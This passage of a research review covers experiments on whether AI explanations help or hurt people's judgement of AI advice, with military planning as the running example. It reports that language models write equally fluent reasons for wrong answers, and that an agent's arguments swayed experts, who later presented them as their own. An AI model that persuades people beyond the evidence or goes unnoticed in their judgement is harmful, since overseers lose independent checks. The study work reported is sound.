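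The trial shows that explanations failed to protect trained people from bad advice, which is worrying, but it does not show that explanations made them more likely to follow that advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent when the display also marked the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI. The gain from adding the markings was not statistically significant.

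### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explaining the AI's advice nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference.

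The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together reached 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people were 81 per cent accurate and the two together reached 90 per cent. They suggest this is because people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI.

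Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into explanations, which goes further than their analysis supports. They compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. They had too few studies to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. More importantly, they pooled overall performance, and the lack of an average effect on it is compatible with the pattern Bansal and colleagues described.

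Explanations have sometimes helped. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) checked 29 results for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Twenty-one showed none. In three, teams achieved it with or without explanations. In the other five, explanations did seem to help, and all five sets of explanations let people check the answer itself, for example by drawing a route through a maze. This suggests that being able to check the answer is what helps people catch errors. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were published, so the pattern is a well-supported hypothesis and not yet a tested rule.

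### Car prices and harmful switches

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations increase the harmful use of advice. In their experiment, published in *Decision Support Systems* as *Unveiling the hidden layer*, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their minds. The AI was right only half the time because the researchers had altered some of its inputs to induce errors. For 102 participants, the display also showed how much features of the car had contributed to the verdict.

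Matschak and colleagues counted harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, and helpful switches, from wrong to right. On average, people made about 1.0 harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones. The published correlations imply roughly 1.14 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without, and roughly 0.64 helpful switches with explanations and 0.56 without. With 200 people, chance could easily produce either difference, so the randomised comparison points towards harm from explanations but doesn't establish it.

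The main conclusion, that explanations can foster overreliance, rests on a statistical model of participants' questionnaire answers. People who had seen explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who gave higher transparency ratings also tended to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. When the model controlled for these beliefs, higher transparency ratings were associated with fewer harmful switches, but this association was weaker than the harmful one through the two beliefs.

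There are two problems with this. First, the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not beliefs about competence or responsibility, and they asked about those beliefs after the twelve decisions. Someone who had just deferred to the AI several times might well describe it as competent and responsible to make sense of having done so. Second, transparency's overall association with harmful switches in their model (0.173) was almost identical to its association with helpful ones (0.174), although they claim it affected harmful switches without comparable effects on helpful ones. This looks like a lower threshold for accepting advice, with people readier to change their minds whether the switch was harmful or helpful.

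The idea about responsibility is still worth pursuing. If an explanation makes a decision feel like the software's, a person has less reason to check it. An experiment could test this by varying who is held responsible for the result.

### Whether the experiments themselves breed complacency

People who judge fifty reviews in a row for a few dollars will probably stop trying at some point, so the experiments may have measured boredom. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this at LMU Munich in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and match each to one of five professions. The AI made one mistake in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions.

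In the single sitting, acceptance of wrong advice rose by about 13 points between the first block and the last, and people spent less and less time on each biography, as the objection predicts. But people who did the work in short sessions accepted more wrong advice on average. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the researchers suspect that many short sessions were as tiresome as one long one. They leave the cause open, and a study of 47 people in four groups could hardly establish it.

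Boredom could inflate the absolute level of overreliance in these studies, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold in a military headquarters. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between displays, because two groups that do equally long runs of the same task both get bored, even if only one sees explanations. Boredom could explain a difference between them only if it made people more susceptible to explanations in particular. Not all the experiments were long, either. The clinicians judged only nine patients, and explanations still failed to protect them from biased advice.

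### Hard cases and short deadlines

The difficulty of the decision has more effect on whether explanations help. In a second Munich experiment, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people the same kind of biographies, with an AI that was right 74 per cent of the time. They focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and rated each one's difficulty by how much unaided participants disagreed about it. People who saw highlighted words accepted the wrong advice on easy biographies less often than people who saw no explanation. That advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and seemed to reverse on the hardest.

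This may also explain the odd result on book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided. The evidence is not strong, though. The change in acceptance with difficulty only just reached significance, and the change in accuracy did not. When Zhang and colleagues compared each display with people's unaided answers, they found no significant differences between displays at any level of difficulty. They also analysed only wrong advice, so a fall in F might mean that people became more suspicious of all advice, not that they got better at telling good advice from bad. If the pattern holds, a planning officer who already knows that floods have damaged the bridge can use an explanation to catch the error, but one who doesn't know has far less to check the explanation against.

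Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right half the time. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT. To vary the pressure, everyone worked under three payment schemes: 50 cents for each right answer; 50 cents for each right answer, with 80 cents deducted for each wrong one; and 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds.

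The deadline harmed people's decisions the most. With either kind of explanation, people under time pressure were worse both at switching to correct advice and at keeping their own correct answers. They used only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had for each review, so they rushed more than they needed to. The threat of losing money made people who saw highlights more likely to switch to correct advice, without making them abandon more of their own correct answers, but it removed the benefit that ChatGPT's reasons had without the threat.

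Haduong and Smith also failed to replicate a finding by Schemmer and colleagues, whose experiment used fake hotel reviews and a very similar interface. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlights made people switch to correct advice more often, but Haduong and Smith found that, with no added pressure, highlights made people switch to it less often. Because such similar experiments found opposite effects, neither is a safe basis for predicting what an explanation will do in a command post.

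The best-supported finding is that explaining a classifier's advice rarely makes people more accurate than giving them the advice alone, and does not reliably expose the classifier's errors. Studies of laypeople and clinicians support this, as does the meta-analysis. Explanations also make people accept more wrong advice in some tasks but not others. Bansal and colleagues found this effect in two of three tasks, Alufaisan and colleagues did not find it, and the 2026 experiment leaves it unproven. It is a risk to test for in each decision aid, especially on cases its users could not have solved unaided.

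## What written reasons from language models do to people's judgement

A researcher had to write the reasons for Bansal and colleagues' logic questions by hand. A language model can now write such reasons in seconds, and chatbots usually add them whether or not the user wants them. This makes it easy to attach an explanation to every recommendation from a planning aid, good or bad.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took factual questions with two possible answers and asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a fluent paragraph each time. Participants later rated, on a seven-point scale, how well these paragraphs justified the answers. The average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

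People's explanations seem to reveal more about whether their advice is correct than a language model's do. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, cite a study by Graeber and colleagues (2024) of people who gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped accurate advice spread more than inaccurate advice, largely because the explanations of correct answers were richer and more persuasive. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's explanations of correct and incorrect answers differ much less in these qualities. A staff officer vouching for a bridge that nobody had inspected might hesitate, and the commander might notice, but a model's written explanation would show no such hesitation.

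### Reasons, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 adults in the United States eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question, and participants did not know that it was right only half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. Each person saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

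The first two columns of figures below are the published rates, in per cent. The rest follow from them by the formulas already given. The last column assumes that a better AI would not change the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
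| Reasons | 78.2 | 82.8 | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Reasons and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

When people saw answers without explanations, they accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, so d' starts below zero. The choice of questions caused this, since the wrong answers were often the ones people already found plausible.

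Reasons made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Averaged over the displays with and without links, H rose by about 9 points and F by about 7. Adding reasons to the bare answer moved the threshold from −0.61 to −0.86, a larger shift than chance would easily produce. d' rose by only 0.17 (95 per cent range −0.15 to 0.48), so people may not have become any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

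Links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so d' rose by 0.49 (range 0.19 to 0.78) while the threshold hardly moved. An informative explanation should have this effect, but the result was still poor, since people with links accepted 68 per cent of the wrong answers.

The display that gives the best accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. When it is right half the time, links alone give the best accuracy. Reasons alone would do better than links alone once the AI was right about 75 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent links and reasons together would do best. Someone choosing a display for a good planning aid only by accuracy would therefore include the reasons, despite the higher F.

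When the model gave a wrong answer without links, adding a paragraph of reasons also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one were right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people probably click more, so the links may have helped less than this suggests. The linked pages were also genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, and other aids may cite worse sources.

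Three of the twelve paragraphs written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil opened with "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted 73 per cent of wrong answers when there were no reasons, 83 per cent when the reasons were consistent, and 70 per cent when the reasons contained a contradiction. So a visible contradiction brought acceptance back to about the level without reasons.

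In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the contradictions occurred on three particular questions rather than being assigned at random, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to rely on correct advice. The explanations were also short, and the researchers warn that readers may miss a contradiction in a long technical text.

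An officer who doubts an aid may question it further. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people do this with ChatGPT. Each participant answered three questions with its help, then went through them again, this time asking it to explain in more detail, give sources or reconsider. They ended with the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Checking sources seems to have been more useful than asking for more explanation. In 11 cases someone reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and 7 of those involved checking a source. These numbers are small, and the researchers offer them only as context for the larger experiment.

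### Neutral prose and persuasive prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested with 320 people whether more persuasive written explanations increase reliance on AI. Laura Marusich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, had also worked on the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which short rules had no detectable effect on how often people followed an AI.

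Half the participants judged whether a person's income was above a certain level, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o gave predictions that were right for about three-quarters of the incomes and just over two-thirds of the students. Within each task, one group saw only the prediction, while the other three groups also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

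The researchers preregistered their predictions before the experiment. They expected more persuasive text to lower accuracy, raise reliance and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (test statistic F(3,312) = 0.91, about what chance alone would give). The displays also did not clearly change the link between confidence and accuracy. They did affect reliance (p = 0.03), though not in the order the researchers had predicted. Only the neutral text increased reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone. The persuasive text came close, and the extremely persuasive text had a weaker effect, possibly because people found its exaggerated and at times manipulative language hard to believe.

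People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral text than when it gave no text. Explanations in a military aid would presumably be written in neutral prose too, and these results suggest that a sober tone does not prevent them from increasing reliance. The results do not show that neutral text persuades more than extreme text.

The remaining findings are exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after seeing the main results. Wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase in reliance, and in some conditions acceptance of them rose more than acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues describe this as reduced discernment. That may be so, but they judge it by the gap between the two acceptance rates, which can also narrow when people become more willing to accept predictions in general but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

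The exploratory finding would help explain why accuracy stayed level. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, an explanation that raises H and F by 5 points each should raise accuracy by 2 points. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, F has to rise 2.3 times as much as H. But an experiment of this size could miss a 2-point gain, so the level accuracy is also compatible with plain persuasion.

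People took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text. Timing started only once the whole text was on the screen, so the wait for it to appear does not explain the delay. Eighty people saw each style of display. The number who were more accurate than the AI was 24 with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral text, 18 with persuasive text and 19 with extremely persuasive text. These differences could be due to chance.

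Written explanations may help people understand an AI without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used language models to turn numerical scores for each input into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores in 93 per cent of cases. Their understanding of the AI's reasoning tended to improve greatly, but the stories had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

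### Diagnoses by medical students

Medical students resemble staff officers more closely than online workers do, because they are trained in the decisions they are making. Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 of them, in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 clinical cases, for 3,855 diagnoses in all, and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses for each case. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73.4 per cent of cases, and divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, and others also read the clinical reasons for it. Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a student gave to the correct diagnosis.

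According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. With five diagnoses to choose from, the formula for yes-or-no decisions needs the loss of accuracy on wrong advice in place of the change in F:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9 points

Yet Khanna and colleagues give the net gain as 3.2 points. They report the two effects three times, with different figures each time, which explains the discrepancy.

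| Where the figures appear | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +4.3 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| Text of the results | +6.0 | −4.4 | +3.2 |
| Table of results | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 |

The stated gain belongs with the second pair. The figures may come from different statistical models, but the main results don't reconcile them, so 1.9 and 3.2 are both best treated as rough. The direction is not in doubt. Explanations help on average as long as the AI is right more than 52 per cent of the time on the least favourable pair, or 42 per cent on the most favourable. The formula predicts this result, which the title calls a paradox, for any persuasive explanation from a fairly accurate AI.

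Khanna and colleagues predicted that explanations would do more harm when the advice was wrong than good when it was right. In the abstract's figures the two effects were about equal, and in the other two sets of figures the benefit was larger.

The effects of explanations were much larger than the averages when either the student or the AI was right, but not both. When the student's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, students finally gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 74.6 per cent without an explanation and 88.4 per cent with one. When the student was right and the AI wrong, they gave it 35.7 per cent without an explanation and 21.3 per cent with one. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, explanations improved reliance on the AI and reduced self-reliance, each by about 14 points. The average effect was positive because the AI corrected students more often than it misled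 them. That average is of little use to a commander who keeps officers in the process so that they will hold on to a correct judgement when the software is wrong.

#### How accurate people take the AI to be

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students believed the AI to be, working backwards from how far they moved their probabilities. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis the probability p before the AI recommends it, and the AI is right with probability μ. If its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives the probability the student should hold afterwards:

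pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

A student who begins at 30 per cent should move to about 82 per cent on the advice of an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time. If the student moves to 92 per cent instead, they are treating the AI as if it were right 87 per cent of the time.

On this measure, students who read explanations treated the AI as 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent accurate when it was wrong. The abstract emphasises the first figure, which is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy of 73 per cent. But students without explanations also overestimated the AI, at 83.9 and 75.8 per cent, so explanations added only about 4 points when the AI was right and 3 when it was wrong.

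The students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the explanations barely changed this. They gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, by 9 points with explanations and 8 without. A weakness of the estimate is that a student who rereads the case after seeing the advice and finds new support for it will appear to have trusted the AI more.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, examined the question more directly by comparing people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, people tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when it gave an explanation, which agrees with the students' behaviour. Such an overestimate does the least damage when an aid is nearly always right, and the most on cases the aid is more likely to get wrong.

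#### Reasons beside a probability

In Khanna's study, showing the AI's uncertainty gave students some protection when the AI was wrong, but adding reasons removed most of that benefit. Half the students saw a single recommended diagnosis, and the other half saw the AI's probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent for those who saw a single diagnosis. Adding reasons to the probabilities cut the 18.2 per cent to 11.6. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes an uncertain recommendation feel settled, and they would rather show reasons only when the AI is confident.

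Another experiment, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, is described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). People caught 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they issued a revision that dropped the phrase, reported that the differences in catching errors among the four displays they tested had narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. The revised reading is safer. A gap of 21 points would matter a great deal if it held up, but for now it is a reason to include a bare probability among the displays in a trial.

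These effects may also extend to doctors. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions with several kinds of help, including text explanations from a language model. According to DHInsights, adding explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

### Judgements without an answer key

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, resembles planning more than tasks with a known answer do. Researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT asked 228 evaluators to decide which of 48 real proposals on health equity should go forward. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the results. Some proposals came with no AI advice, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4,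 and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these conditions.

The evaluators had to apply objective criteria, which concerned facts they could check, and subjective criteria, which called for an opinion. In a plan to cross a river, for example, the load the bridge can carry would be objective, and whether the northern approach would surprise the enemy would be largely subjective.

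When GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they had read a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference when it failed a proposal on objective grounds. This suggests that people defer to reasons only when they can't check them, though the experiment did not test this directly. Records of mouse movements offer some support, since people who clicked more on the AI's advice about objective failures were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it came with a rationale.

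The 72 experts were as susceptible as the 156 other screeners. However, the researchers defined "expert" loosely, to include anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, reviewer or financial sponsor. The result is a reason not to assume that seniority protects people, but it is weak evidence about officers with years of planning experience.

No version of the study reports that adding rationales to the AI's recommendations improved decisions. Whether rationales made decisions worse is less clear, because the reported results changed between versions. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions and found that people screened better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Rationales increased compliance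 but did not improve screening quality over the bare recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not.

The measure of quality was agreement with human experts, of whom there were four, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the research. A panel of four can misjudge an unusual proposal, just as a board of senior officers can misjudge an unusual plan. According to the same summary, people agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75 per cent of the time when they saw its advice, with or without a rationale, and 54 per cent of the time when they didn't. If rationales barely changed agreement overall, their effect must have been concentrated in certain recommendations.

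The effect was concentrated in recommendations to reject. In the newer version, according to Wright, rationales substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but the expert panel would have advanced. Accepting a mistaken recommendation to reject is overreliance, even though it looks like caution. A planning staff could make the same mistake if an aid wrote three fluent paragraphs explaining why the southern crossing was too risky. The staff would drop the plan early, and no later failure would reveal that it had been the best one.

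Experts who use a language model throughout an analysis may not notice how much of their judgement comes from it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points, the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin flip decided which method the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the favoured method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

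Since both methods were defensible, this was not overreliance. The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from a willingness to go along with the agent. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These answers are the more troubling result for anyone who has to review a staff's work, because a commander whose staff did the same could ask for its reasons, get the software's rationale again and mistake it for independent support.

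## Why explanations persuade, and when they help people catch errors

Explanations made people accept more wrong advice in some of these experiments and made no clear difference in others, while links to sources made people accept less of it. A buyer can't try every display on every military task, so it would help to know why the results differ. Psychologists have long suspected that people take a reason as a sign of competence regardless of its content. Researchers who study AI advice have since argued that it matters more whether the explanation lets people check the advice and how much work checking takes.

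### Reasons with nothing in them

The idea that an empty reason can persuade goes back to an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes it. A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to the bare request, and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed if the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Langer called this kind of reason "placebic", meaning that it has the form of an explanation but gives no information.

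Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a mock diet app. Three groups of ten people chose meals for an imaginary mother whose least favorite food was salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose the salad when the app gave no explanation. Four out of ten chose it when the app described its calculations and certainty, and four out of ten chose it when the app gave only the placebic explanation that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it. Trust ratings were also similar with real and placebic explanations, and mostly lower with none.

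This is weak evidence, since a gap of four people between groups of ten could easily be due to chance. The placebic text also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. A message from a planning aid that the northern route is the best option contains the same kind of promise.

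Other experiments suggest that bad explanations can make people trust an AI less. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al.) asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how it worked than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir et al., 2019), an image-classification experiment, people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

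People can recognize a good explanation and still be swayed by irrelevant detail and length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked more than 300 people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones, which restated the finding. Irrelevant information about the brain added 0.23 points, and extra length independently added 0.22. When another 255 people had to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

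Expertise offers some protection against irrelevant detail in explanations. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found in an online study of 430 people that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert. In the original 2008 study, which the paper summarises, neuroscientists rated good explanations lower when they included it. An army engineer would probably notice irrelevant detail about bridges that impressed an infantry officer. But a commander has to approve plans that draw on a dozen specialisms and is a layperson in most of them.

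Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 people on why jargon can make explanations more satisfying. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers had invented the words, but it had no such effect on complete explanations. It made the source seem more expert in both cases, so perceived expertise can't fully explain the effect. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. For example, "the bridge will carry the tanks because its trafficability supports armoured movement" only repeats the claim, but a reader who doesn't know the word "trafficability" may assume it refers to an engineer's calculation. The effect shrank when people had to answer a question about the explanation or write their own explanation.

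Most of this research, however, measures satisfaction rather than reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. In the study, 27 students attempted visual puzzles in which one picture was missing from a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a map of the regions that had influenced the AI. The explanation made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, then stayed about level at 48.8 per cent with the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

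The idea that reasons reassure people regardless of their content is partly right, but it can't explain why some explanations make people reject more wrong advice.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person who receives advice can accept it, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the advice. People weigh the likely benefits of each option against the time and mental effort it takes, and choose the one that seems more worthwhile.

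The model is verbal, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let q be the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, k the chance that checking would correct an error, B the value of a right answer and C the cost of checking. Checking is then worthwhile if

q × k × B > C

Suppose someone expects an aid to be wrong one time in five and can check it perfectly. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother. A useful explanation reduces the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed because they didn't reduce it enough. In Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, for instance, studying the reasons took about as much effort as studying the question.

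They tested the model on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the exit was wrong. Some participants' results count in more than one study, so the participant numbers below add up to more than 731.

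| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; highlighted path or no explanation | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
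| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer; highlighted path or no explanation | The larger payment and the path each reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to follow, and on explanations of hard mazes |

The results mostly fit the model, but the path did not reduce overreliance in medium mazes, where the model predicted it would. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, which is possible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. The zero in the third study is striking, but only 15 people saw the blue path.

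The written directions listed every step ("left, up, right") and were so tedious to follow that people who received them relied on wrong advice about as much as people who received no explanation. If people took any explanation as a sign of competence, the directions should have increased overreliance. But a list of turns is much less impressive than three paragraphs of confident prose, which may still have that effect.

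In war B is enormous, but C is high too, because an hour spent checking one recommendation is taken from the rest of the plan. Officers may therefore not check everything. This fits Haduong and Smith's finding that a deadline damaged decisions more than the threat of losing money did.

The inequality also shows how reassurance can cancel the benefit of an easier check. If fluent reasons lower the officer's estimate of q from 20 per cent to 5, the value of checking falls by three-quarters. The explanation would then have to reduce the effort of checking by more than three-quarters to make checking more worthwhile than before. The maze studies can't show which effect would be larger with a fluent explanation, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that might affect trust. For example, they called the system only "the AI" and gave no figure for its accuracy.

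The mazes also made it easier for explanations to help, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A planning aid, however, can recommend a bad route and support it with reasons that are all true.

### Whether the answer can be checked at all

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that insight into the AI's reasoning is mostly irrelevant. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a computer science problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. One such problem is to colour each point in a network with one of three colours so that no two points joined by a line match. Finding a colouring can take an exponentially long search, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. Similarly, following a highlighted path through a maze is much easier than exploring dead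 ends to find the way out.

Highlighted words in a hotel review show what the classifier responded to, but they don't offer that kind of check, because a reader who finds them odd can easily think of an excuse for them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports that explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

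Verification is a matter of degree, and a check may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it, or the reverse. Fok and Weld point out that a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no legal path. Similarly, an officer who finds that the woodland on the northern approach is thinner than the aid claimed has lost one reason for the plan but hasn't shown that the plan is bad. But finding that a bridge the plan depends on has collapsed would rule the plan out.

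Predictions about an enemy are much harder to verify than either. Suppose the aid predicts that the enemy reserve will stay where it is for two days, and cites quiet radios, an absence of fuel convoys and the enemy's habits in earlier battles. The officer can confirm all three facts in an hour. But an enemy commander who meant to move tonight would also keep the radios quiet and hide the fuel. The facts fit both intentions, so however the explanation is written, the officer can't quickly check the prediction before the reserve moves.

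This distinction helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. In the mazes, explanations reduced overreliance only when the task was hard. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with biographies, highlighted words seemed to help only when the task was easy. A large maze is hard because the search is long, but anyone can recognise a valid path. With a hard biography, people can't tell the right profession even when they look at the relevant words, so highlighting those words doesn't help. Whether explanations help with military planning therefore depends on whether the officer would recognise the right answer on seeing it, not just on how difficult the planning is. An officer is likely to recognise the right answer about the load a bridge can carry, but unlikely to recognise it about an enemy's intentions.

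### Why people's explanations favour the truth

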